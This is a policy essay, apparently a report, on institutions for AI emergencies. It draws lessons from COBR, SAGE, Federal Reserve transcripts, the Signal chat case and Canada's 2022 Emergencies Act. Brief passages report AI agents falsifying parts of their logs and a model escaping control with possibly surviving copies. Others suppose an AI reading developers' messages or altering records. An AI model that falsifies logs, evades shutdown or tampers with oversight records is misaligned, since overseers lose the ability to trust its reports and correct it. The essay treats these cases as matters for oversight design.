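None of these accounts mentions a power to order a shutdown, convene the government in an emergency or act if the President cannot be reached. The force is a policy group with senior members, and officials told the Journal that it would leave managing risks primarily to industry. None of its four leaders comes from the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. If another Fable 5 case arose, the force could advise, but someone else would have to issue the order.

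The first meeting, on 15 October, set up three committees. Michael heads the one on incident reporting and the government's response, Kupor the one on critical infrastructure, and Ferguson the one on law enforcement, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. Michael's committee is to develop procedures for developers to give the government early warnings. The White House account of the meeting did not mention any discussion of new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

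Two days later, Clayton said that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the task force was considering mandatory incident reporting. Clayton cited an incident in which Anthropic agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. He said the government had immediately told Anthropic to help those affected and prevent it from happening again. Officials can evidently get a developer to act without a formal order, at least when the incident is minor and the remedy is easy.

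The police role may conflict with the effort to improve reporting, because companies will be slower to share a half-understood incident if the group receiving the report also coordinates enforcement. McGuinness had warned the Lords about "blame-storming", his term for gathering after a failure to decide whose fault it was instead of fixing the problem. The task force seems to have recognised the conflict for operators of critical infrastructure. On 12 November it discussed how they could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. AI developers need similar protection, though perhaps only a rule that reports they make within a day can't be used as evidence against them.

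At the same meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents. The work was more urgent because a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats was due to expire in December. The force's report is not due until February 2027. The force's mandate could then be extended or pass to a permanent agency, so the crisis role it lacks could still be added.

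### Adapting the old machinery or building something new

In the Lords debate on 4 June, Lord McNally, who had served on COBR, took up a suggestion for a "COBRA-type committee" on AI. He wanted a committee that would anticipate problems and advise on what the government was doing, which is closer to the American task force. COBR handles the acute phase of a crisis and then closes. The committee he described could be valuable before an emergency, but giving it COBR's name might lead people to assume that it could also manage one.

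An Australian proposal would instead put an AI crisis plan inside the government's existing crisis management framework. In the Medicare case, a plan with a named lead agency could have brought OpenAI's warning to the Prime Minister's office days sooner.

Britain has a strong case for adapting COBR to handle AI emergencies. COBR has staff on duty at all hours, a practised secretariat and access to every minister whose powers might be needed. Many effects of an AI emergency, such as a failed payment system or an overloaded hospital, would also be familiar to its staff. A separate AI body would have to build all this and would still depend on the same departments. McGuinness warned that extra committees can look impressive on a chart but go unused.

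COBR's main weakness is that its general procedures contain very little about AI models. If an AI emergency happened now, officials would have to work out during the crisis who leads, which experts to believe and whom to call at the AI companies in San Francisco. A short AI annex to the Amber Book could settle these questions and would take little effort to write and rehearse. Independent technical staff are harder to assemble at short notice. If Britain creates any new institution for AI emergencies, the best choice would be a permanent, legally protected version of the institute that already tests the models.

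The American case is less clear, because the machinery exists but a President can decide not to use it. The Super Intelligence Force could recommend that the Deputies Committee meet within hours of a serious AI report, with CAISI and the NSA both present, and that their findings be recorded in any order restricting a model. This would need no new agency, but it would depend on a President willing to wait a few hours for the meeting, unless Congress made the meeting a condition of using the power to restrict models.

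## How SAGE seated scientific experts in British emergencies

Few ministers in COBR can judge a disputed scientific finding themselves, so they rely on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a group of experts that forms for one crisis and then disbands. SAGE advised on the volcanic ash cloud of 2010, the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and the Salisbury poisoning of 2018. Its work on Covid-19 lasted two years, longer than its work on any earlier crisis, and a public inquiry has since examined that work closely.

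### How advice reaches ministers

COBR activates SAGE under the UK Government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024). The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, who usually chairs SAGE, can also call a precautionary meeting before COBR has met. Patrick Vallance, then the Adviser, called one for the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020. An AI emergency would need the same early start, because eminent experts are hard to assemble quickly.

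SAGE has no permanent members. The chair, any co-chair and a secretariat from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) choose participants for each crisis from government, universities and industry. The department in charge should already have a list of names for a known risk, but the secretariat has to find people for an unforeseen one when the emergency happens.

SAGE participants debate the evidence. Observers from government departments listen and report back, speaking only to ask a question or clarify a point. Subgroups do the detailed work on topics such as modelling or human behaviour, and someone from each attends SAGE to present it. SAGE then agrees a consensus statement of what the experts know and how confident they are. According to GO-Science (2024), Vallance and his co-chair Chris Whitty, England's Chief Medical Officer, often walked straight from SAGE into COBR during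 the pandemic to explain the advice, and short minutes followed.

Ministers therefore usually question only the one or two people who relay the group's advice. This is quick, but Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's First Minister, set up a separate Scottish group partly because her ministers could not question SAGE's scientists directly. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025), Hallett's report as chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that the Scottish group also often struggled to reach senior decision-makers. Scotland's Chief Medical Officer, the main person explaining science to its ministers, attended only 8 of the group's 40 meetings in 2020.

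In mid-March 2020 the government created new ministerial committees. Vallance told the Inquiry that until May it was less clear how SAGE's advice reached these committees, although the Prime Minister's office still received it directly. An AI plan should state who receives the experts' advice if another committee takes over from COBR.

### Advice and decisions in 2020

SAGE's experts are supposed to estimate what a measure would do, and ministers decide whether its benefits outweigh its harms. For example, SAGE advised on 4 June 2020 that standing one metre apart carried between two and ten times the risk of standing two metres apart. Ministers weighed that risk against the damage the two-metre rule was doing to businesses, and on 23 June Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the shorter distance.

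The line between advising and deciding also held in October, when Vallance and Whitty learned of a plan for three tiers of local restrictions shortly before it took effect. Vallance emailed the Cabinet Secretary that cases would probably rise and that ministers needed to understand what they were choosing. Ministers went ahead, but the email shows that their chief scientist had not endorsed the plan. An adviser could write a similar note in minutes before a shutdown order.

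Ministers sometimes did not ask for advice, as when they announced Eat Out to Help Out, a restaurant discount scheme, on 8 July 2020 without telling SAGE or Vallance beforehand. GO-Science argues that objecting after ministers had approved the scheme would have overstepped the advisers' role. That view seems too strict, at least for AI. Warning ministers about a danger does not take the decision away from them, and a minister who knows little about AI models may not know what to ask. Technical advisers should be free to volunteer a warning at any point before an order takes effect, and afterwards if the order is doing harm.

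Politicians also repeatedly said they were "following the science", which made political choices sound like scientific results and encouraged people to blame the scientists for them. In a press survey in late 2021, three quarters of the pandemic advisers reported serious abuse, including death threats. An AI expert who recommended switching off a popular service might face similar abuse.

### What critics disputed

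More than 350 scientists contributed to SAGE's work on Covid-19, but this did not guarantee a broad range of expertise. The organisers recruited through existing networks and depended on people who could take time away from their normal jobs, according to the Inquiry summary reproduced in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling subgroup, described its links with the behavioural subgroup as "non-existent initially", and the same problem returned in the 2022 mpox outbreak. Economic advice came separately, through the Treasury. An AI group made up only of model testers would have a similar gap, because it would lack people who know how a shutdown would affect a hospital or a payment system.

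Critics also objected to secrecy. SAGE first met in January 2020, but the government began publishing its advice regularly only on 29 May, more than two months into the first lockdown. Officials cited security because SAGE belongs to COBR and sometimes handles sensitive subjects. ITV's *What is the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies* (2020) quotes Ian Boyd, a former government scientific adviser, who feared that outsiders would try to change SAGE's advice. Vallance favoured publication because it let other scientists look for mistakes. By the end of April 2021, 684 papers and minutes were public, according to the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*. Previously, SAGE's papers had been published only after an emergency ended.

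Secrecy might be justified for longer in an AI emergency than in the Covid-19 pandemic, because a paper explaining how a model escaped could help someone repeat it, or could reach the model itself. The current guidance allows a closed subgroup of security-cleared experts whose conclusions stay unpublished. An AI group would probably use such a subgroup and so lose the outside scrutiny that Vallance wanted.

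Political advisers' attendance caused another dispute. Officials from the Prime Minister's office and the Treasury observed SAGE meetings, as officials had in earlier emergencies. In April 2020 it became public that Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, had attended. Observers like him can hear how uncertain the science is instead of relying on a summary. But scientists may soften an unwelcome conclusion when a powerful adviser is listening, even if he says nothing. The chair of an AI body could admit such observers while the experts explain their evidence, then ask them to leave before the experts agree on their advice.

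In May 2020, David King, a former Government Chief Scientific Adviser, responded to SAGE's secrecy by founding Independent SAGE, a rival group with no official role. It held public meetings online and gave people a second expert opinion. But it also recommended policies, so its audience had to separate scientific findings from judgements about what was worth doing. A rival group outside government would be less useful in an AI emergency because it would not have the developer's logs, so a second team with access to the evidence could do more.

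### The cost of a single consensus view

SAGE's consensus statements go back to the swine flu pandemic. Deirdre Hine's 2010 review of the response recommended giving ministers a "unified, rounded statement of scientific advice". GO-Science defends the method as quick and rigorous. When teams of modellers disagreed about R, the average number of people an infected person infects, they checked whether someone had used different data or assumptions. If a sound result still differed from the others, the statement expressed less certainty. In September 2020, for instance, SAGE had high confidence that infections were rising fast, but only moderate confidence that R was higher than its latest estimates.

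This method works less well when everyone makes the same mistake. Until mid-March 2020, the plan was to use measures short of a lockdown to keep the epidemic to a manageable wave. According to the BBC, Vallance later said scientists had been wrong to think they could control the epidemic so precisely.

According to The Independent, the Inquiry's earlier report, on the years before the pandemic, found that advisory groups lacked the freedom to express dissent and that groupthink often weakened their advice. Civil Service World's *Covid inquiry groupthink and churn fuelled UK governments poor pandemic response* names Jenny Harries, the head of the UK Health Security Agency, among the witnesses who rejected the idea of groupthink. The finding is weaker evidence about SAGE in 2020, where most participants described the debate as robust, according to GO-Science. GO-Science is defending its own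 system, but it draws on the participants' evidence to the Inquiry.

A consensus statement can also hide a split among the experts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six of ten experts put the chance that an escaped model still has running copies at 5%, and the other four put it at 60%. The average is 27%, which none of them believes. A range of 5% to 60% is better, but ministers still couldn't see from it that there are two groups. They also need to know why the groups disagree, because if the dispute is about whether one server log is genuine, somebody might settle it within an hour. The current guidance asks SAGE to report how many experts agree and where any disagreement comes from, so an AI body could keep the consensus statement and add one paragraph on the split.

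### The Inquiry's recommendations and the government's reply

Hallett concluded that SAGE had worked well and needed no fundamental change. Four of her recommendations concern SAGE, and the UK Government (2026) replied to them in March.

| Recommendation | Government's reply |
|---|---|
| Invite representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland from the start | Done: their chief scientific advisers may observe, and may participate where their expertise or the emergency calls for it |
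| Keep a register of willing experts and refresh it through open calls | A register exists; GO-Science will refresh its selection process in 2026 and consider open calls in the longer term |
| Publish technical advice and minutes as early as possible, except where there is good reason not to | GO-Science will try to publish SAGE's advice as soon as practicable, but ministers may still withhold some advice |
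| Give participants standard terms, payment for time away from their jobs, and security advice | GO-Science will update terms and support by 2027 and write guidance on compensation |

SAGE's system for inviting experts had flaws in early 2020. In January it invited the Chief Scientific Adviser for Wales, whose job did not cover health, and nobody from the Welsh Government attended until 11 February. Northern Ireland's health science adviser was ill from 12 February to 23 March. A roster of experts for AI crises would need a deputy for each expert and regular checks that everyone listed still does relevant work.

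In its reply, GO-Science is cautious about open calls because it fears having too many applicants to assess and a register too large to use in a crisis. AI planners could start with a narrower call for the skills government lacks. The promised guidance on compensation would also cover private companies whose staff serve for long periods. If the money goes to the company, the expert remains on its payroll, which would be awkward when the emergency concerns the company's own industry.

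### Who understands an AI model

SAGE could find virologists and modellers with no stake in the virus, but independent experts on an advanced AI model are much harder to find.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a handful of companies. It said that government has the mandate to protect national security but lacks the private sector's knowledge. According to the report, four companies were expected to invest up to $320 billion in AI in 2025, and private owners held almost 94% of American AI computing power. These figures do not count experts, but they are indirect evidence of where experts work, because people who want to study the largest models tend to work at the companies that have them.

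Egan and colleagues also point out that government has knowledge the companies lack. Anthropic, for example, has worked with the US nuclear security agency since early 2024 to find out whether its models pose nuclear risks. An emergency body would need experts from both government and the companies, because an engineer may understand a model's answer without knowing whether it would help someone build a weapon.

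The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, can supply testers who do not work for a developer. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in February 2026, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), that the institute assesses models before release and helps developers reduce the risks, while most British regulation checks compliance afterwards. Egan and colleagues want the US government to make CAISI its lead body on AI risks and fund it properly.

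Testers can tell ministers what a model they have tested can do, but not where it is running now or what it did yesterday, because that information is in the logs of the developer and its cloud providers. They may never have seen the model at all, because tests before release could easily miss a research prototype like the one behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Five ways to seat AI experts

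A standing roster of experts with security clearance would be fastest, because vetting takes far longer than an emergency. Under the SAGE guidance, planners should already include some vetted scientists wherever advice may depend on secret intelligence. Those scientists agree with intelligence officers what they can pass on to the others. But a roster member who left a developer two years ago may know little about its current models, so members would need regular access to new ones. If developers controlled that access, members might hesitate to criticise them.

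Staff seconded from rival developers would know more about comparable models, and could start at once if they were already working in government. Their bias would be hard to predict, because a rival might gain customers from a shutdown but might also oppose one for fear of being shut down next. The rival would also learn its competitor's secrets.

Hallett found a similar conflict of roles in Northern Ireland, where the Chief Medical Officer, Michael McBride, advised the whole government while helping to run the health department. McBride said his professional advice was independent, but Hallett doubted that he could separate it from the department's interests and recommended ending his management role. Experts seconded to an AI body should likewise leave their employer's payroll and wait before returning to that employer.

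Company experts in evidence-only seats answer questions but don't join the discussion of what to do. This takes almost no extra time and keeps their knowledge available. It reduces industry capture but doesn't prevent it, because the experts can still leave out facts. SAGE's scientists advise in a similar way, but SAGE's chair often stays while ministers decide. An expert with money at stake should leave before the discussion of what to do begins.

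Disclosure is the easiest rule to adopt. SAGE participants had to declare relevant personal and business interests, which the government published in GO-Science's *SAGE COVID-19 register of participants’ interests*. For AI, the declaration should cover shares, share options, consulting fees, research funding and past employment. Officials could collect it in advance to avoid delaying a meeting. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest or add technical knowledge. Excluding everyone with a past link to a developer might leave nobody who understands the model. A more practical rule would exclude anyone with shares in the affected company or a direct competitor from the final discussion, but let former employees without shares stay.

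Pairing experts with opposed interests gives each a reason to point out what the other omits. For example, the developer's engineer could be paired with one from a cloud company whose servers the model may have entered. Their disagreement would be real, which helps groups more than an assigned critic does. But hearing both takes longer, and ministers may be unable to tell which engineer is right. Two AI developers would make a poor pair if both wanted to avoid a precedent for shutdowns.

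No government has tested these arrangements in an AI emergency. SAGE's record gives some support for rosters and disclosure, and much less for secondments from rivals or pairs of opposed experts. The most workable combination is probably a vetted roster of experts with declared interests, with company staff seated only to give evidence. It would add a pair of opposed experts when a disputed fact could change the decision and there are a few hours to examine it.

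### Whether to admit the affected developer

The affected developer can answer questions that nobody else can, such as which copies are running and how to stop them. It might also know that the alarm is false, and it can warn officials that an order will not work as written. If US officials did want to restrict only foreigners in June, an Anthropic engineer could have told them before they signed that this would mean switching the models off for everyone.

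But the company has the most to lose from a shutdown and the most control over the evidence. Its staff can also make honest mistakes, as OpenAI's on-call team did when it advised against stopping the test in June. A company that hears which options officials are considering can lobby against them before the body decides. In a loss of control, the AI system might also be able to read the developer's messages, so telling the company about a planned shutdown could alert the system.

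The developer should therefore be available to the body but not sit on it. An engineer with access to the logs could answer members' questions over an out-of-band channel, with someone who has tested the model ideally doing the asking. The engineer would leave before members compared options, and the company could put its objections in writing. After choosing, members could ask the engineer whether the order was technically possible, revealing no more than necessary. If they suspected the company of hiding something, they would do better to secure the cloud provider's logs before contacting the company.

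## What recording did to debate at the Federal Reserve

The best measurements of how a record affects candour in a committee come from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors in Washington and the twelve presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks. The FOMC's transcripts show how members talked both before and after they found out about the recording, while Kennedy's tapes show only how advisers talked when they did not know about it.

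### How five years became the rule

Until 1976 the Fed's staff wrote a detailed account of each meeting and released it after five years. In 1975 a law student, David Merrill, sued for quicker access, and the courts sided with him (Todd 2016, *A Corollary of Accountability*). The committee stopped producing the accounts in May 1976. According to a later Federal Reserve memo, it said the benefits did not justify the cost. But the first court ruling had come earlier that year, so cost was probably not the only reason.

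Staff kept taping the meetings to help them write shorter minutes. They transcribed the tapes, recorded over them and kept a copy of each transcript. The staff director, Stephen Axilrod, asked for permission to destroy these copies, but nobody would give it, so he put them in a drawer, according to Notes on the Crises (2026). Some governors probably knew about the transcripts for years, but others had no idea. One participant recalled in Forbes assuming that the small microphones in the table were for amplification.

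Most members learned that transcripts of their meetings existed on a conference call on 15 October 1993. House Banking Committee chairman Henry Gonzalez had been demanding records, and Fed chairman Alan Greenspan was about to testify. The Fed soon agreed to publish transcripts that were at least five years old, after removing confidential information about individuals, businesses and foreign central banks, as American Banker's *FOMC agrees to issue meeting transcripts five years old or more* reported. In February 1995, it formally extended the rule to future meetings.

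Greenspan and others settled on a five-year delay, according to Todd, mainly because they thought it was the longest the Justice Department would defend against a freedom of information request, not because it best protected candour. Gonzalez had wanted videotapes released within as little as 60 days, and several committee members thought three years would be enough.

### What changed in the debate

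Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) tested whether members became less willing to disagree with him. Members often objected aloud and then voted with the chairman, so the votes hide much of the disagreement. The paper used a dataset that Meade had built by reading the transcripts, which classified 1,205 statements of preference as agreeing with Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanting a lower or higher one. Members voiced less dissent after 1993. According to VoxEU, off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions also gave way to prepared statements.

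Comparing meetings before and after 1993 can mislead, because the economy also changed that year and gave members different things to argue about. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, therefore compared newcomers with colleagues who had decades at the Fed, since both sat in the same meetings and discussed the same economy. They reasoned that newcomers had more reputation to gain or lose from a published transcript. If newcomers' behaviour changed more after 1993, publication is the likelier cause.

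Hansen and colleagues studied the 19 members serving in October 1993, over the four years before and after. They used software to sort the vocabulary of the transcripts into 40 topics and identify the ones that went with voiced dissent in Meade's data. This let them estimate how likely each speaker was to disagree. They also analysed the two main parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members present views of the economy they have spent weeks preparing. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal.

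| Measure | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited in the economic discussion | +53% | +48% |
| Statements made in the policy discussion | −16% | −34% |
| Questions asked in the policy discussion | −29% | −52% |
| Estimated chance of voicing no dissent | −1% (not significant) | +3.5% |

The last column compares a newcomer with a colleague who has 20 more years at the Fed, with the difference given as a percentage of the average before November 1993. It is more reliable than the other columns, partly because the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed short interjections. As a check, Hansen and colleagues tested for the same differences as if the rule had changed in October 1990, and found almost none.

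Newcomers therefore prepared better but conformed more. They brought more data and a wider range of topics to the economic discussion, but when the committee discussed what to do, they spoke less often and kept closer to their colleagues' topics. The evidence that they questioned less is stronger than the evidence that they dissented less, because Hansen and colleagues found no significant effect when they applied their newcomer test to Meade's original measure of dissent.

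Hansen and colleagues tested which effect mattered more by measuring whether topics that a member raised turned up later in other members' remarks. By this measure newcomers became more influential, and the researchers conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. Their clearest results compare the policy discussion at one meeting with that at the next. But newcomers had begun to sound more like their colleagues in those discussions, so they could have scored higher without persuading anyone. The comparison within a single meeting is more convincing, because there newcomers had widened their range of topics and still gained influence, by about 2% to 7%. Neither study shows whether interest rate decisions got better or worse.

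### Why an emergency could be different

The FOMC meets eight times a year on dates its members know in advance, and publication helped by making them prepare better between meetings. Members of an emergency decision body may have an hour's notice, so a record can hardly improve their preparation. Most of their discussion would resemble the second part of an FOMC meeting, in which members react to a proposal on the spot. Newcomers went quiet in that part once their words were published. A full public record might therefore do more harm in an emergency than it did at the Fed.

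In the Fed's data, unscheduled conference calls are the closest thing to emergency meetings. Hansen and colleagues left them out of their main analysis because some transcripts are missing and the calls followed no fixed structure. The Fed held 35 of these calls in the eight years, only eight of them after October 1993. On many of them, Greenspan mostly passed on information.

Both studies also compare members who believed that no transcript would survive with members who expected publication after five years, so they cannot show whether a ten-year seal would have protected candour better than a five-year one. Ministers with long public careers might behave like the Fed's veterans. An outside AI expert attending a first crisis meeting is more like the Fed's newcomers, and may be the person whose questions the group most needs to hear.

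### How records disappear

Committee members can avoid the record by talking outside the recorded meeting. Laurence Meyer, a former Fed governor, recalled that Greenspan would visit the governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. These visits probably do not explain the change after 1993, since Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they left the governors out. But they show how easily the important discussion can happen before recording starts. Recording rules may also cover only one of several bodies. The Fed's Board of Governors releases no transcripts or minutes of its closed meetings, and the latest minutes publicly available in 2024 dated from December 1966, according to Notes on the Crises (2024).

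Messaging apps make the problem worse. In March 2025, senior US officials used a group on Signal, an encrypted app, to discuss imminent air strikes on the Houthis in Yemen. Kunzelman (2025) reported that the group included Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and national security adviser Michael Waltz. Hegseth posted the launch times of the aircraft. Images of the chat show its messages were set to disappear after a week (Michigan Public, 2025). The public found out only because someone had added the editor of The Atlantic, apparently by mistake.

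American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued under the Federal Records Act, which requires agencies to document their decisions. Two days later Judge James Boasberg ordered the officials to make their best efforts to save the messages from 11 to 15 March. By then the Treasury could find only part of the chat. In June, in *American Oversight v. Hegseth* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), Boasberg ruled that he could do nothing about messages already deleted, because American Oversight had argued that nobody could recover them. But he ordered the agency heads to report any other chats at risk to the acting Archivist of the United States, who then had to ask the Attorney General to act and had to notify Congress.

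The acting Archivist was Rubio, who had been in the chat. Boasberg also considered the written rules of the officials' departments adequate. Those rules gave staff up to 20 days to copy a message into an official system, so a message set to vanish after a week could be gone 13 days before the deadline. Under earlier rulings, private groups can sue an agency over inadequate rules but not over an employee's failure to follow adequate ones. In September 2025 the two sides said they might settle the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. Hegseth* showed no final ruling as of July 2026.

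An emergency body needs a rule that messages be copied to the official record immediately. Members will use their phones in the middle of the night even if the manual forbids it, so it is better to give them an approved app that saves every message automatically. The app should run on an out-of-band channel, separate from the normal network, because an AI system inside that network might alter the record as well as read it.

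### Four records and their closure periods

An emergency body could keep four different records and keep each confidential for as long as its contents require, though much of the argument about candour treats the record as a single thing. The periods in this table are proposals, since the Fed studies tested only one period.

| Record | Who keeps it | What it contains | Closed for | Who may open it early |
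|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision log | The body's secretary | Who attended, what evidence they had, the options, the decision and the time | 30 days | The decider |
| Attributed minutes | The body's secretary, with a copy at the national archive | Each member's position and reasons | 5 years | The ex post reviewer |
| Full audio | The national archive | Every word | 10 years | The reviewer, with a judge's permission |
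| Dissent memorandum | The national archive | An objection, written before the order takes effect | 5 years | The dissenter, who may send it to the reviewer or to a legislative oversight committee |

The decision log barely reduces candour because it doesn't attribute opinions to individuals. Minutes that name speakers would preserve the passing doubts that COBR's minutes may omit, but they also carry most of the risk to candour that the Fed studies identified, so they should not be published soon.

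Sealed audio settles disputes about what the minutes left out. But members who know that a reviewer may hear it within months could be as guarded as if the public were listening. One remedy is to let the reviewer use the audio but not name speakers until the seal expires, except for the decider, who is accountable for the order.

The dissent memorandum discourages conformity because doubters can benefit from having their dissent on record. Vallance's email about the October 2020 restrictions served this purpose without any formal rule. If memoranda became routine, cautious officials might file one every time to protect themselves. Limiting each memorandum to one page and requiring it to predict what will go wrong would help prevent this, and the reviewer could also check the prediction.

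Whatever delay is chosen for releasing records, the law should set it before the first emergency and keep the records closed until it ends. The Fed's committee stopped keeping detailed accounts of its meetings after a court threatened to open them early. An emergency body that expected the same might stop keeping minutes.

### Logs, lawyers and dangerous details

In an AI emergency, the most important evidence may be in the developer's systems. A reviewer would want the logs of what the model did, its instructions, the tools it could use, and the exact version that was running. Developers update models often, and a repaired model may no longer behave as it did during the emergency. The same trigger that convenes the body should therefore suspend routine deletion at the developer and its cloud providers.

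Logs need protection from the model as well as from the company, since OpenAI's agents falsified small parts of theirs in July. Continuously copying the logs to storage that the model cannot write to would help. The developer could also record in the decision log a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Even a small change to the file produces a different hash, so a reviewer could detect later tampering.

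Keeping the model itself is riskier. A saved copy of a model that had escaped control would be worth stealing, and somebody might run it again. Encrypting the copy, storing it on a machine with no network connection, and splitting the key between the government and the developer would reduce the danger. If that still seemed too risky, the body could order the copy destroyed after independent testers had repeated the most important tests.

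Legal privilege could keep much of the rest secret. In American law, it lets a company withhold what its staff and lawyers tell each other in order to get legal advice. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that this protects the communications but not the underlying facts. A court could make a developer disclose when its agents broke into a server, but the developer could still keep secret its discussion with lawyers about whether to warn the victim. A reviewer of the decision would need that discussion most, and executives facing lawsuits have good reason to hold it with a lawyer present. Governments can also withhold legal advice, as Canada's did from the inquiry into its 2022 emergency.

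A legal duty to keep a decision log would avoid part of this problem. The log would record who decided to stop a model or delay a warning, when, and on what technical grounds, and any legal advice would go in a separate file. Lawmakers could also let developers show privileged papers to the official reviewer without losing the privilege in other cases. Most US federal appeals courts do not allow this now, so a company that opens its files to an agency risks having to give them to everyone suing it. The drawback is that victims could not use those papers in court.

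Some details, such as a working jailbreak, attack code or the method that detected a hidden copy, may need to stay secret longer than the rest of the file. They belong in a separate annex so that they don't delay the release of everything else. A fixed period of secrecy would not suit them, because one flaw may be harmless in a month and another still dangerous after ten years. Independent testers could review the annex every year and release what is no longer dangerous. The developer should advise them but not decide, since it may also want to hide an embarrassing mistake.

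## Time limits and compulsory review in Canada's 2022 emergency and the AI shutdown bills

A record of an emergency decision is of little use unless somebody has to examine it. Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 sets an end date for every emergency declared under it and requires an inquiry afterward. The government first used the Act in February 2022, against protests by truck drivers and their supporters. The inquiry supported the government's decision, but two courts ruled against the government. Politicians in Washington, California and London have now proposed powers to shut down AI systems, but none of their proposals includes both a fixed end date and an independent inquiry.

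### How the Emergencies Act works

The Emergencies Act replaced the War Measures Act, under which police had detained hundreds of people without charge in October 1970. It covers four kinds of emergency, with time limits from 30 to 120 days. A public order emergency, the kind declared in 2022, has the shortest limit, 30 days.

To declare an emergency, the cabinet needs reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency exists. A national emergency is an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. It must either seriously endanger people's lives, health or safety on a scale that a province cannot handle, or seriously threaten the government's ability to protect the country's sovereignty, security and territory. A public order emergency must also arise from a threat to Canada's security, as defined in the law that governs the Canadian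 Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The part of that definition at issue in 2022 covers actual or threatened serious violence against people or property for a political, religious or ideological purpose.

A declaration takes effect at once, but within seven sitting days the government must ask both Houses of Parliament to confirm it, and the emergency ends if either refuses. Ten senators or twenty members of the Commons can later force a vote on revoking it. A committee drawn from both Houses reviews how the government uses its powers, and its members swear an oath of secrecy so that they can see confidential orders. To extend the emergency beyond 30 days, the cabinet must again have reasonable grounds and win a vote in each House. Once the emergency ends, the government has 60 days to set up an inquiry and 360 days to put the inquiry's report before Parliament.

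The cabinet can act first, but it needs Parliament's support to continue. An AI shutdown power would need the same order, because a model could spread widely while legislators debated whether to allow a first response.

### Nine days in February 2022

The protesters, who opposed Covid-19 rules, filled central Ottawa with trucks from late January. Others blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge to Detroit. On 10 February Prime Minister Justin Trudeau convened the Incident Response Group, an emergency committee of ministers and senior officials, which met again on 12 and 13 February. The full cabinet discussed the Act on the evening of the 13th and left the final decision to Trudeau. He spoke to the provincial premiers the next morning, heard objections from several, and declared the emergency that afternoon.

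Some relevant advice did not reach ministers. On 13 February, Brenda Lucki, the head of the national police, wrote to a minister's chief of staff that police had not yet used all their existing powers, but she did not say this in the ministers' meetings. Police reopened the Ambassador Bridge the same day under ordinary law, which supported her view. A one-page dissent memorandum, like the one proposed for AI emergencies in the previous section, would have given her a way to tell the ministers.

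The emergency measures banned certain gatherings and let banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. Police cleared central Ottawa between 18 and 20 February, and the Commons cancelled its sitting on the 18th because of the operation. The Commons confirmed the emergency on 21 February by 185 votes to 151. Trudeau revoked it two days later, while the Senate was still debating.

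Parliament's main check therefore came after the police had finished most of their work. The review committee first met in March, after the emergency powers had ended. The 30-day limit was never tested because Trudeau ended the emergency three weeks early. The approaching Senate vote may have influenced him, but so may the fact that the streets were already clear. An AI shutdown would probably also do most of its good or harm early, within hours. Legislators voting later could decide only whether to continue it, so the committee that supervises it should be set up in advance.

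### An inquiry and two courts

In April the government appointed Paul Rouleau, an Ontario appeal judge, to lead the inquiry. He heard 76 witnesses, including Trudeau, and his report reached Parliament on 17 February 2023, a day before the deadline. He concluded with some reluctance that the cabinet had met the threshold, but he did not find the supporting facts overwhelming and thought reasonable, well-informed people could disagree. He also thought that better policing and cooperation between governments could have prevented the emergency.

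The government gave Rouleau confidential cabinet papers, which Canadian governments rarely do, but claimed legal privilege over an important document, its lawyers' opinion on what counts as a security threat under the Emergencies Act. The director of CSIS, David Vigneault, had advised that the protests did not meet the definition of a security threat in his own agency's law. He still supported the declaration, because the lawyers thought that the same words could have a broader meaning in the Emergencies Act. Rouleau had to decide whether the cabinet's belief was reasonable without reading the legal opinion on which it partly depended.

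Civil liberties groups also challenged the declaration in court. In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that it was unreasonable and that some of the measures had violated constitutional rights. He found that ordinary law could have dealt with most of the protests and that the evidence did not meet the security definition. He also admitted that he might have supported the declaration if he had been one of the people deciding in 2022. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026, almost four years after the emergency.

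Rouleau had to explain how the emergency came about and how the government used its powers, but his opinion about the threshold had no legal force. The judges had to decide whether the cabinet had obeyed the law, and they read its limits more strictly than he did. An AI law would need both kinds of review, because an inquiry cannot strike down an order and a court might not examine why a police chief's advice did not reach the cabinet.

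In Canada, the government chose its own reviewer and could withhold the central legal opinion from him. An AI law could improve on this by letting a senior judge appoint the reviewer and by entitling the reviewer to read legal advice in confidence. The law should also define its own threshold for an emergency. Rouleau recommended removing the CSIS definition from the Emergencies Act because Parliament had written it to control intelligence gathering, not to decide when an emergency exists.

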